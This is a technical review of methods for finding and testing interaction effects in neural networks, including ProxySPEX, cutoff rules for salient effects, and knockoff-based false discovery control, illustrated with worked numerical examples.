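Running a large model tens of thousands of times per explanation takes too much computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by training a faster model to imitate the large one. They mask random subsets of the input, record the network's outputs, and fit gradient boosted trees to them. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no questions about which variables are present. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

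The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be computed exactly without running the network again. The calculation starts from the predictions at the ends of the branches and works upwards. Where the tree splits on variable i, the coefficient for a set S is the average of the two branches' coefficients for S, and the coefficient for S with i added is half their difference.

A collection of trees can have tens of thousands of nonzero coefficients, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough to match the fidelity of the full list on reviews and captioned images. ProxySPEX can then refit the retained coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, and it uses the refitted values if they predict held-out outputs better.

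Trees are a good proxy only if interactions build on effects that involve fewer inputs, because a tree chooses its splits one at a time. In an exclusive-or of two switches, flipping one doesn't change the output averaged over the other's settings, so the tree gains nothing by splitting on either. If one switch also has an effect of its own, the tree will split on it and then find the interaction inside the branches.

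### How Butler and colleagues measured the hierarchy

Butler and colleagues call this structure hierarchical, meaning that a large high-order coefficient usually comes with large coefficients for its subsets. To measure it, they took 20 samples from review classification and image captioning and ran SPEX until its fidelity exceeded 0.9. They then listed the k largest coefficients and checked for subsets in three ways.

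The direct subset rate measures how often removing one variable from a set on the list leaves another set on the list. It stayed above 80% for every k tested. The staircase rate is the share of sets that can be built by adding one variable at a time, in some order, with every intermediate set on the list. It was close to 100%. The strictest measure requires every subset to be on the list. It fell as k grew but still favoured the hierarchy.

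The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes single variables. Removing the only member of a single-variable set leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output and is usually large. Suppose a list of 100 sets contains the empty set, 79 single variables and 20 pairs, and only one member of each pair is also on the list as a single variable. The direct subset rate is 90%, although the rate for pairs alone is 50%. Reporting the rate separately for pairs and larger sets would avoid this problem.

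The finding also concerns Fourier coefficients and doesn't carry over to dividends. A network that computes only a three-word AND has no dividends on the single words or pairs, yet its eight equal Fourier coefficients pass every hierarchy test. Some of the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found may therefore reflect how Fourier coefficients represent AND effects. That is fine for fitting trees, which can learn such a function, but a large AND effect among three words doesn't imply that each pair of them has one too.

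### How much ProxySPEX saves

Butler and colleagues set the number of runs for n variables at α·n·log₂n, with α between 2 and 8. For 80 variables this is about 1,000 to 4,000 runs, compared with 27,648 for SPEX at its usual setting. They tested on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. The main baseline was the lasso, fitted to single variables only.

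ProxySPEX explained about 15% to 25% more than the lasso on average, and its lead grew with the number of runs because the lasso stopped improving. With so few runs, SPEX was often no better than the lasso. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same fidelity. But it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT on reviews and five times faster for the larger CLIP model on images, because fitting the trees also takes time.

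ProxySPEX also used the explanations to choose which variables to remove to change the output the most. The variables it chose had over 20% more influence than the lasso's. This is a useful check because an explanation scores better when it finds combinations that matter in the actual model.

### Training examples and attention heads

The same search works for anything an experimenter can remove. In one case study, the input variables are the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The output v is the trained network's margin in favor of the correct class for one test image. Each run requires training a new network on a subset of the images, which would normally take far too much computation, so Butler and colleagues used existing results from 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the data.

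ProxySPEX was applied to 60 test images to look for two kinds of interaction. Redundant images have less influence together than the sum of their separate influences, and these were often near-duplicates. Synergistic images have more influence together than that sum, and they sometimes came from different classes. For one image of a car, the synergistic images were a sports car with a similar low body, a boxy yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle with a horizontal stripe.

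I find these examples plausible but weak as evidence. There are 1.25 billion pairs of training images and only 300,000 runs, so some pairs could look important by chance. The output is also noisy here, since retraining on the same images with a different random start would change it. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for picking synergies is imperfect, and for one frog image it picked redundant pictures of birds. Retraining without the selected images, together and separately, would be a direct test.

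The other case study treats attention heads as variables. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 in each of its 32 layers, and Butler and colleagues studied three layers (96 heads) at a time. They masked a head by setting its output to zero. The value v was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

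Butler and colleagues then used the explanation to decide which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy than the lasso's at every pruning level they report, and higher accuracy than the best of 5,000 random choices. They also report that the pruned model sometimes did better than the full one. With 111 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence, but the consistency across levels and layers is encouraging.

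Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently. In later layers, interactions accounted for more of the variation, and they were mainly between heads in the same layer. An explanation that scores each head separately is therefore probably least reliable in the later layers.

### What the search misses

SPEX depends on most totals containing no more than one large coefficient. If a network has thousands of moderate effects, several fall into the same total, their signs interfere, and the decoder fails or recovers only the strongest. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. More runs help, but doubling the number of totals doubles the number of runs needed.

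ProxySPEX also works poorly on interactions that don't build on smaller ones. Butler and colleagues constructed a function with ten Fourier coefficients, each on a random set of five variables, and none on smaller sets. Boosted trees did poorly on it, even though it is extremely sparse. SPEX is better suited to such a function because it doesn't use the smaller sets to find the larger ones.

Both methods can also miss a high-order AND effect that matters a great deal for the real input. A random mask keeps every word of a ten-word pattern only once in 1,024 times, so an effect of 5 on that pattern adds only as much variance over random masks as a single word with an effect of 0.31. But the network's output on the unmasked text includes the full 5. A fidelity score computed from random masks barely drops when the explanation omits this effect, so a high R² is not evidence that the explanation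 is right about the real input. Comparing the explanation's prediction with the network's output on the full text is a quick extra check.

Finally, the assumed number of interactions acts as a hidden cutoff. SPEX users choose b, the number of random masks to combine, which gives 2ᵇ totals per draw. For a 1,000-word input, b = 4 gives 16 totals and requires 2,688 runs, while b = 8 gives 256 totals and requires 43,008 runs. SPEX accepts a coefficient only if it dominates its total, so whether an effect appears in the explanation depends on b and on which other effects share its total. In ProxySPEX, the cutoff is the number of coefficients kept after pruning. Keeping 200 produces a list of about 200 whether the network has 20 large effects or 2,000.

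With b fixed at 8, SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71 over the same range, so SPEX left more of the model's behaviour unexplained on longer reviews. The drop in coefficients could easily be a result of the search running out of capacity, rather than the model using fewer interactions on longer texts.

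## Choosing a cutoff between salient and negligible effects

The AND-OR split and the noise term shorten the list of effects, but most of the remaining effects are small without being exactly zero. Researchers still have to decide how small an effect must be before an explanation can leave it out. They use several rules, which can give quite different lists for the same input. None of these rules controls an error rate, so an effect that passes can be called salient but not statistically significant.

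### The rules in use

One rule keeps every effect above a fixed share of the largest effect on the same input. Li and Zhang, in their paper on symbolic concepts, keep a set S if

$$|I(S)| > 0.05 \cdot \max_{S'} |I(S')|$$

They raise the share to 10% when they want a stricter list. Ren and colleagues use both values in one table of their 2023 paper, with 5% for three language models and 10% for a small network trained on television news data. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* rescales the absolute effects so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then keeps those above 0.1. With about 2,000 effects per input, the smallest is usually close to zero, so this method is nearly the same as the 10% rule.

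Another rule sets one absolute tolerance for all inputs, as a percentage of the average change in output between the fully masked and the full input. Zhang and colleagues use 2%, the same tolerance as in their AND-OR fit. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 3% to follow interactions during training. The tolerance has a clear meaning, because dropping one effect below it can't change any output by more than that amount.

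A researcher can also keep a fixed number of effects, such as the top 100, or a fixed percentage of all candidates. The prompt-sensitivity paper checks how well the top 3% and the top 5% match the model's outputs. A percentage is hard to apply to longer inputs, because the top 3% would be about 61 effects for ten variables but 63,000 for twenty.

The last rule, the one-at-a-time removal from the 2021 paper by Ren and colleagues, is based on fidelity instead of size. They measure the loss of fidelity from each removal by the sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and the explanation's outputs over all masked inputs. Removal can stop at a chosen number of effects or when the match becomes too poor. The procedure needs no further runs of the network, since the outputs on all the masked inputs are already known.

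### Four rules on three words

The phrase "not very good" has seven effects, excluding the empty set. From largest to smallest in absolute value, they are −2.8 for "not good", 2.0 for "good", 0.5 for "very good", −0.2 for "not", 0.12 for all three words, 0.1 for "very" and 0 for "not very". For the tolerance rules, suppose that the output changes by an average of 4.0 between the fully masked and full inputs in this dataset.

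| Rule | Cutoff | Effects kept | R² over the eight outputs | Output for the full phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the average output change | 0.08 | 6 | 1.000 | −0.28 |
| 3% of the average output change | 0.12 | 5 | 0.996 | −0.38 |
| 5% of the largest effect | 0.14 | 4 | 0.993 | −0.50 |
| 10% of the largest effect | 0.28 | 3 | 0.990 | −0.30 |
| Top two effects | none | 2 | 0.932 | −0.80 |
| Greedy removal while R² stays above 0.95 | none | 3 | 0.990 | −0.30 |

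The network's output for the full phrase is −0.28. The three-word effect is exactly 0.12, which equals the cutoff under the 3% rule. Ren and colleagues count effects that equal the cutoff, so the rule keeps five effects. If effects had to exceed the cutoff, it would keep four.

The three effects that pass the 10% rule are "good", "not good" and "very good". They give 2.5 instead of 2.6 for "very good", −0.8 instead of −1.0 for "not good", and 0 for every input without "good". The squared errors over the eight outputs sum to 0.11, and the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean sum to 10.68, so R² is 1 − 0.11/10.68, or about 0.99. For most purposes, these three effects are as good an explanation as the six that the 2% tolerance keeps.

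Lowering the cutoff to add "not" to these three effects slightly improves the average match, as measured by R², but worsens the match on the full phrase, which is probably the input a reader cares about most. The three-effect list leaves out −0.2, 0.1 and 0.12, which nearly cancel, so the error on the full phrase is only 0.02. Adding "not" (−0.2) leaves out only 0.1 and 0.12, and the error grows to 0.22.

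Greedy removal also doesn't strictly follow the order of size. After the zero effect, it removes the three-word effect of 0.12 before the effect of 0.1 for "very", because the three-word effect changes only one of the eight outputs, while "very" changes four. It then removes "not", which leaves the same three effects as the 10% rule. Removing "very good" next would lower R² from 0.99 to 0.93, so it is natural to stop at these three effects.

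### When one effect is much larger than the rest

If the cutoff is a share of the largest effect, a change in that one effect can change which others count as salient. Suppose the effect of "not good" is −12 instead of −2.8. The 5% cutoff rises from 0.14 to 0.6, and the effect of "very good" no longer counts as salient. But the network still scores "very good" at 2.6, as it did before, while an explanation without that effect gives 2.0.

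The largest effect may also hardly matter. In the earlier example of an output that shifts by 0.01 depending on whether the number of visible words is odd or even, the ten-word effect of 10.24 would put the 5% cutoff at 0.51, so "very good" would again fall below it. Removing noise before applying the rule protects against this. The maximum should also leave out the empty set, whose effect is the output on the fully masked input. A language model's log odds for one token could be −10 with every chosen word masked, which by itself would put the cutoff at 0.5.

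Rescaling causes a further problem when researchers compare two prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* changes an unimportant detail of a prompt template, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and scores how much each salient effect moves. The score is the absolute difference between the two rescaled effects divided by their average absolute size, so it is 0 for no change and 2 for a reversal of sign. If the new template doubled the "not good" effect to −5.6 and left every other effect as it was, the rescaled effect of "very good" would fall from 0.18 to 0.09, which is below the cutoff. The paper keeps any effect that is salient under either template, so "very good" would stay in the comparison and score 0.67, even though its effect before rescaling didn't change.

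Rescaling doesn't account for all the instability the paper reports, because it can't reverse a sign, and about half of the salient effects reversed sign when the model's answer changed between templates. Rescaling is more of a concern for the results on changes in magnitude, and it would be useful to see those with both templates divided by the same number.

The rule also may not meet an assumption in the theory of sparse interactions. Ren and colleagues assume in their 2023 proof that the cutoff is far below the average size of the output on masked inputs, measured relative to the output on the fully masked input. In the three-word example, this average is about 0.79, and the 5% cutoff of 0.14 is 18% of it. Whether 18% counts as "far below" is debatable, and an unusually large effect would raise the percentage.

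### Weak predictions and unusual datasets

A cutoff set as a share of the largest effect has no minimum, so some effect always counts as salient, even when the network's output barely depends on the input. If we divide every output in the three-word example by 100, the probability of a positive review stays between 0.497 and 0.507 whichever words are visible. The 5% rule still keeps the same four effects, because its cutoff also shrinks by a factor of 100, to 0.0014. One of them, the effect of "not", is −0.002 and changes the probability by about a twentieth of a percentage point.

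An absolute tolerance handles this case well. A tolerance of 0.08 excludes all the effects, since the largest is now 0.028, and so correctly classifies the network as indifferent. An absolute tolerance also works better for comparing two inputs to the same model, because it treats an effect of 0.1 the same way on both.

However, a tolerance makes the number of salient effects for one input depend on all the other inputs in the dataset. If adding easy reviews raised the average output change from 4.0 to 8.0, the 2% cutoff would rise to 0.16. "Not very good" would then have four salient effects instead of six, even though the phrase and the network hadn't changed.

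The average output change is also a poor measure of effect size when positive and negative effects cancel. On "not very good", the full input differs from the fully masked one by only 0.28, even though the largest effect is 2.8. In a dataset of such phrases, a 2% tolerance would be 0.0056, or 0.2% of the largest effect, so nearly every effect would count as salient. Researchers can spot this problem by reporting the cutoff in log odds alongside the percentage.

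Keeping a fixed number of effects avoids both problems, but the researcher chooses the count. The top 100 contains 100 effects whether the network needs 10 or 500. A fixed number is fine for testing how well a list of a given length works, but it isn't evidence of how many effects are salient.

### Small effects that add up

Every size cutoff is applied to effects one at a time, but leaving out many small effects can change the output a lot. Suppose an explanation drops 1,900 effects of size 0.04, each half the 0.08 tolerance. If their signs are random, they will typically sum to about 1.7 on the full input, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.85. If most had the same sign, the error would be far larger.

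The tolerance in the AND-OR fit doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the full list of effects. The only way to know whether the dropped effects add up to a large amount is to rebuild the outputs without them and compare them with the original outputs.

The 2021 paper by Ren and colleagues also measures this with a ratio that looks only at the unmasked input:

$$R_\Omega = \frac{\sum_{S\in\Omega}|I(S)|}{\sum_{S\in\Omega}|I(S)| + |\Delta|}$$

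Here Ω is the set of retained effects, and Δ is the difference between the network's output and their sum. In the three-word example, the three effects kept by the 10% rule score 5.3/5.32, or 0.996. Adding "not" to Ω lowers the score to 0.962, because the remaining dropped effects no longer cancel. The ratio is easy to compute, but it can be high just because the dropped effects happen to cancel on one input. R² over all the masked inputs is a better measure of whether the whole explanation works.

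Ren and colleagues plot this ratio against the number of effects kept for networks trained on the television news data, and find that a few effects are enough to make it high. Chen and colleagues do much the same with a measure they call matching precision, which also becomes relatively high with only a few interactions. Such a curve is more informative than a single cutoff because readers can see how much each added effect improves the match and choose how many to keep for their purpose.

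A cutoff based on fidelity can miss high-order AND effects because they barely change the average match. With ten variables, greedy removal would discard an exact ten-word effect of 5 before a single-word effect of 0.25. A stopping rule should therefore also limit the error on the unmasked input.

### The test with the top 100 effects

The main published test of fidelity for a shortened AND-OR explanation is the one in which Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 largest effects for each input and added a constant. They used ten variables for image and language models and nine for a network that classifies 3D point clouds. Their measure of fidelity was

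$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \sum_{T} \big(v_x(T) - \hat h_x(T)\big)^2}{\sum_x \sum_{T} \big(v_x(T) - \bar v_x\big)^2}$$

where x runs over the inputs, T over all the ways of masking each one, ĥ is the shortened explanation with its constant, and v̄ is the average output for that input. The result was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models.

Each input has its own average in the denominator, so an explanation doesn't score higher for capturing that the network is more confident about some inputs than others. To score well, it has to predict how the output changes as particular variables are added or removed.

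The size of the reduction depends on what the 100 effects are compared with. Ten variables have 2,048 AND and OR effects, and 100 is about 5% of them. But 100 is about 10% of the 1,024 outputs, and about 20% for the point-cloud network, which has 512 masked versions of each input. These are still large reductions, though smaller than 5% suggests.

The test is still good evidence that the networks respond to masking in a fairly simple way. If the 1,024 outputs were independent, normally distributed random numbers, the 100 largest Fourier coefficients would explain only about 43% of their variance.

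The R² for the top 100 effects is much weaker evidence for any particular cutoff. With their 2% tolerance, Zhang and colleagues find an average of 10 to 79 salient effects per input, depending on the model. The top 100 therefore usually includes effects that are negligible by their own rule. For a model with about 10 salient effects, most of the top 100 fall below the cutoff. A direct test of the cutoff would be to recalculate R² using only the effects that pass it. The result might well be almost as high, but the top-100 figure doesn't establish that.

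The added constant can also hide small effects that add up. An OR effect on six variables is active on 63 of every 64 masked inputs. Suppose an explanation drops 50 such effects, each with a value of 0.05. Together they contribute about 2.5 to almost every output, and the constant replaces nearly all of it. R² barely changes, but the explanation no longer attributes that 2.5 of the log odds to any variable. Zhang and colleagues state that they add the constant to reduce the effect of removing the smaller interactions. Reporting its size would show readers how much of the output it accounts for.

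Finally, an average over masked inputs is a poor guide to the error on any single one. An R² of 0.997 leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained. If all of that error fell on the unmasked version of each ten-variable input, which is one of 1,024 versions, the explanation could miss the output there by about 1.75 times the standard deviation of the outputs. This extreme case is unlikely. Inputs with widely varying outputs also dominate the two sums, so the explanation could fit weak predictions poorly without much effect on R². Reporting the fit separately for the unmasked inputs and for the worst-fitting inputs would show whether either problem occurs.

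### A gap or a smooth decline

The choice of cutoff would matter little if a wide gap separated the large effects from the small ones. The three-word example roughly fits this pattern. Its third-largest effect is 0.5 and its fourth is 0.2, so any cutoff from 8% to 17% of the largest effect keeps the same three effects. The result at 5% is less robust, because raising the cutoff to just above 7% would remove "not".

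Published curves for real networks mostly fall steeply and then have a long tail. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* sorts the effects from 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset, and reports that they drop sharply near the beginning and then quickly approach zero. The prompt-sensitivity paper describes a sharp "elbow" in its sorted effects. Ren and colleagues report in the 2023 paper that effects below their cutoff decrease roughly exponentially.

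In an exponential decline, each effect is smaller than the one before it by about the same percentage, so there is no gap to mark where the salient effects end. On an ordinary plot of 2,000 effects, though, the curve looks as if it has an elbow near the left edge. Plotting the effects on a logarithmic scale would turn the curve into a straight line, and a real gap would show up as a sudden step.

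Combining results across inputs can make it harder to tell salient effects from negligible ones. Li and Zhang average the sorted curves over many samples. If one input had a gap after 20 effects and another after 60, the average would decline more gradually than either. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* pools the effects from all 20 prompts and divides them by the largest. A single prompt with an extreme effect can then make the effects on the other 19 look close to zero. Curves for individual inputs would be better evidence about gaps.

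The count is still meaningful when effect sizes decline smoothly, because it changes fairly little with the cutoff if the decline is exponential. For example, if 50 effects pass a 5% cutoff on a fully exponential curve, 38 would pass at 10% and 62 at 2.5%, so doubling or halving the cutoff changes the count by about a quarter. A slower decline would make the count more sensitive to the cutoff. If the size of each effect were inversely proportional to its rank, 20 effects would reach a 5% cutoff and only 10 would reach a 10% cutoff.

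The theoretical upper bound on the number of salient effects is more sensitive to the cutoff than the exponential curve is. In the 2024 paper on training, Ren and colleagues give a bound that is inversely proportional to the cutoff τ, so halving τ doubles the bound. Each salient effect contributes at least τ to the total absolute effect, so the number of salient effects can't exceed that total divided by τ. The actual number may grow much more slowly as τ falls.

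### What researchers have checked

The prompt-sensitivity paper repeats its analysis with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.15 as well as 0.1, and reports that its main conclusions don't change. This supports its comparisons between models, because a threefold range is wide enough to add or remove a fair number of effects. But all three cutoffs apply to effects rescaled by the largest effect, so the check can't detect a problem with the rescaling.

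Li and Zhang report how often salient effects recur across inputs at cutoffs of 5% and 10%. They also raise the cutoff for one of two networks from 5% to 30% of its largest effect, and find that its stricter lists of salient effects overlap more with the other network's. This suggests that the largest effects are the most reliable, but it doesn't identify a best cutoff. If reliability declined smoothly as effects got smaller, we would expect the overlap to rise steadily with the cutoff.

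In their theoretical work, Zhang and colleagues vary the tolerance, simulate 10,000 possible patterns of average output for each setting, and calculate a quantity that bounds the number of salient effects. This checks the bound but not the measured counts. Measuring the counts at several tolerances would take slightly more work with their method than with others, because their tolerance is both the cutoff and the error that the fit allows. Raising it therefore changes the effects themselves as well as the cutoff between salient and negligible ones. One could avoid this by fixing the allowed error and varying only the cutoff.

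Differences between papers are harder to resolve. The 2023 table by Ren and colleagues compares language models at 5% with a small network at 10%. The comparison holds only because the small network has a higher average count even with its stricter cutoff, so using 5% for all of them could only widen the difference. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports 50 to 150 interactions per prompt and lists a salience threshold among its algorithm's inputs but doesn't give the value, so one can't tell whether its higher range reflects the models, the prompts or a lower cutoff.

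Changing the kind of rule can matter more than changing the percentage. In the three-word example, raising the cutoff from 5% to 10% of the largest effect removes one effect, while switching from the 10% rule to a 2% tolerance doubles the list from three effects to six. Once the effects are available, trying several rules needs no further runs of the model. A paper could therefore give the number of effects kept under a relative rule and an absolute one, with the R² for each list and the error on the unmasked input.

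## Statistical tests for interaction effects

A size cutoff doesn't control the rate of false alarms. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) points out that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when none interact in the data, because it also fits noise. Suppose someone trains a network on 30 features that don't interact. Those features form 435 pairs, and a cutoff at 5% of the largest effect might keep a hundred of them, all false alarms. The list would look much like one from a network that had learned real interactions.

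To get a false-alarm rate, you need a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what it means for a pair not to interact. A test then computes the p-value, which is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Some published tests use a null hypothesis about the data, and others use one about a trained model.

Testing 435 non-interacting pairs separately at the 5% level produces about 22 false alarms, so most researchers in this area control the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and reports the first k pairs, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, for a target rate q. For exactly ten of 435 pairs to pass at q = 0.1, the tenth p-value has to be 0.0023 or less. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent,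 which may not hold for pairs that share a feature. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides kq/m by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 6.7 for 435 pairs, so the tenth p-value has to be 0.00035 or less.

### The H-statistic and its bootstrap

Friedman and Popescu (2008) proposed an early test in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It uses partial dependence: set two features to chosen values in every row of the dataset, leave the other features as they are, and average the model's predictions. Write F_jk for this average and F_j and F_k for the versions with one feature, all shifted to have a mean of zero. The H-statistic is

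$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}^2(x_{ij},x_{ik})}$$

which is the share of the pair's joint variation that the two separate effects don't explain. Gao and Sun give a small table of average predictions that works as an example.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
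| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 130 | 60 |

If the last prediction were 90, raising x₂ would add 20 in every row and H² would be 0. With 130, and all six combinations equally common, H² is 0.23. Adding 100 to every prediction in the x₂ = 1 column leaves the interaction unchanged but lowers H² to 0.02, because the denominator grows. Gao and Sun ranked pairs from the same fitted tree models with and without dividing by this denominator. Without the division, the share of true interactions recovered in the top 15 rose from 0.48 to 0.88.

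Friedman and Popescu were aware that H² doesn't measure influence. They write that an interaction can be highly significant and still matter little compared with the model's other effects. To find only the influential interactions, they suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model instead.

H² is rarely exactly zero, even when the data contain no interactions, so they build a null distribution with a form of bootstrap:

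1. Fit an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature and no interactions.
2. Shuffle the additive model's errors among the rows and add them to its predictions. This gives an artificial outcome with no interactions in it.
3. Train the full model on the artificial outcome, exactly as on the real one, and compute H² for every pair.
4. Repeat many times and compare the real H² with the artificial values.

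The null hypothesis is that the true relationship between the features and the outcome contains no interactions. The features stay unchanged, which matters when they are correlated. If the outcome depends on x₁² and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁, a model can fit x₁x₂ instead and so contain a strong interaction that is absent from the true relationship. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) similarly warns that a rule with several features may reflect only the separate effects of correlated ones. Models trained on the artificial outcomes are prone to the same mistake, so the null distribution partly accounts for it.

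The main drawback is that the network must be retrained on each artificial dataset. With B artificial datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1). If only one of 435 pairs interacts, detecting it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate requires a p-value of about 0.00023, and therefore more than 4,300 retrained networks. The artificial data also contain no interactions, so a low p-value for one pair is good evidence that the real data contain some interaction, but weaker evidence that it involves this pair.

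The additive null hypothesis is still in use. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) derives p-values for adding particular interactions to a sparse additive model, accounting for the use of the same data to select the model's features. This is more useful for building an additive model than for explaining a network.

### Fake features as a control group

Knockoffs provide a false-alarm rate from a single trained model. A knockoff is a fake copy of a feature that relates to the other features as the original does but adds no information about the outcome. If knockoffs score as high in the model as some real features, those features probably don't matter.

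*Deep Knockoffs* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2018) describes the knockoff test for single features. The null hypothesis is that a feature adds no information about the outcome once you know all the others. This hypothesis is about the data, and the model is only a tool for testing it. The analyst must generate a fake copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without looking at the outcome. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.

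The swapping condition requires a fake feature to match the real feature's correlations with other features, as well as its average and spread. Suppose height and weight are correlated and only weight affects the outcome. Shuffling the height column preserves its average and spread but breaks its correlation with weight. Real height would look useful to a model because it partly stands in for weight, while shuffled height would not, so the comparison would wrongly flag height.

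A fake should also differ from its original as much as possible. An exact copy meets the swapping condition but is indistinguishable from the original. Correlation between features limits how different their fakes can be. Under a common method described by Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, two features with a correlation of 0.8 get fakes that correlate at 0.6 with their own originals. This similarity lowers the test's power, the share of true effects it finds.

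The analyst then trains a model on the real and fake columns together and subtracts each fake's importance from its original's. For a feature that doesn't matter, this difference W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates the number of false positives above t. The rule is to use the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

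If 30 features lie above t and 2 lie below −t, the estimated false discovery rate is 3/30, or 10%.

### From single features to pairs

*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) extends knockoffs to pairs of features in feedforward networks. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Diamond, which extends the approach to transformers, tree models and others. Both papers use Tsang and colleagues' definition, under which two features interact if the function can't be split into parts that each omit one of them. The null hypothesis is again about the data, and states that the outcome is independent of the pair's interaction, given the interactions that do matter.

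With 30 features, the procedure is:

1. Generate a fake for each feature, which gives 60 columns.
2. Train a model on all 60.
3. Score every pair of columns, except a feature with its own fake. This gives 435 all-real pairs, 870 mixed pairs and 435 all-fake pairs.
4. Adjust the scores for the importance of the single columns.
5. At each possible cutoff, use the pairs above it that contain a fake to estimate the false discovery rate.
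6. Take the lowest cutoff with an estimate within the target, and report the all-real pairs above it.

DeepROCK's network starts with an extra layer that feeds each feature and its fake counterpart into the same unit with equal initial weights, so the two compete for influence during training.

Step 5 estimates the number of false all-real pairs above the cutoff from the number of pairs containing fakes. D is the number of pairs above the cutoff with at least one fake, and A is the number with two. If neither feature in a real pair matters, swapping either one for a fake changes nothing, so the all-real version, the two mixed versions and the all-fake version are equally likely to pass. Since A all-fake pairs passed, the estimate assumes that A false all-real pairs and 2A mixed pairs passed in the same way. In the remaining D − 3A mixed pairs, one feature matters and only the other is interchangeable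 with its fake, so the estimate adds an equal number of false all-real pairs. The total is A + (D − 3A), or D − 2A.

Suppose 40 all-real pairs, 6 mixed pairs and 1 all-fake pair lie above the cutoff. Then D is 6 + 1 = 7, and the estimated number of false pairs is 7 − 2 = 5. Diamond divides this by the 40 all-real pairs to get 12.5%, while DeepROCK divides by all 47 pairs to get 10.6%. An easy mistake is to count only the 6 mixed pairs as D, which gives (6 − 2)/40, or 10%. With a target of 10%, that mistake would lead to accepting a cutoff that is too low under both methods.

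Diamond's denominator is better because it counts only the all-real pairs, which are the only pairs the analyst reports. Diamond's and DeepROCK's estimates differ more when many fakes pass. With 40 all-real, 30 mixed and 10 all-fake pairs, Diamond's estimate is 50% and DeepROCK's is 25%.

Neither formula includes the extra 1 that makes the single-feature rule conservative on short lists. If three all-real pairs pass and no fakes do, the estimate is 0%, which is hard to believe from so small a sample. The proof for the single-feature rule doesn't cover these formulas, so their support comes from the counting argument and simulations.

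### Removing additive effects from the scores

The counting argument relies on non-interacting real pairs scoring about as high as pairs that contain a fake. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that many ordinary interaction scores violate this assumption because they give two important features a higher score than two random ones, even when neither pair interacts. Fakes are rarely important, so pairs that contain one rarely get this boost. Non-interacting pairs of important features therefore rank near the top of the list with few pairs that contain a fake among them, and the estimated false discovery rate stays low while the true rate rises.

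DeepROCK divides each pair's score by the geometric mean of its two single-feature scores:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{|s_{ij}|}{\sqrt{|s_i\, s_j|}}$$

For example, suppose two important features don't interact but have single scores of 9 and 4 and a pair score of 0.6. Two fake features have single scores of 0.2 each and a pair score of 0.02. The real pair's score is 30 times the fake pair's before the adjustment, but both are 0.1 afterwards. If the two real features did interact and had a pair score of 3, their adjusted score would be 0.5, five times the fake pair's.

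Diamond instead learns the adjustment from the scores. It models each pair's reported score as the sum of the interaction, a term for the importance of each of the two columns, a bias that depends only on which columns are involved, and random noise. A regression over all the pairs fits a curve for each column's importance and estimates the bias. The unexplained remainder is the estimate of the interaction. Most pairs don't interact, so the regression mainly learns how high a non-interacting pair tends to score, given how important its columns are.

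### Simulations with known interactions

Both papers use the ten synthetic functions from the work of Tsang and colleagues on network weights, with 20 irrelevant features added to the original ten features. Each function has 20 runs of 20,000 samples, with half the samples in each run used for training. The target false discovery rate is 20%, so on average up to a fifth of the reported pairs may be false.

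Without the adjustment, DeepROCK had almost perfect power but failed to control the false discovery rate. With it, the rate stayed well below 20%, and the ranking of pairs was about as good as before, except for weight-based scores on one difficult function. The layer that makes features compete with their fakes raised power considerably. Derivative-based scores also had much higher power than scores based on the network's weights.

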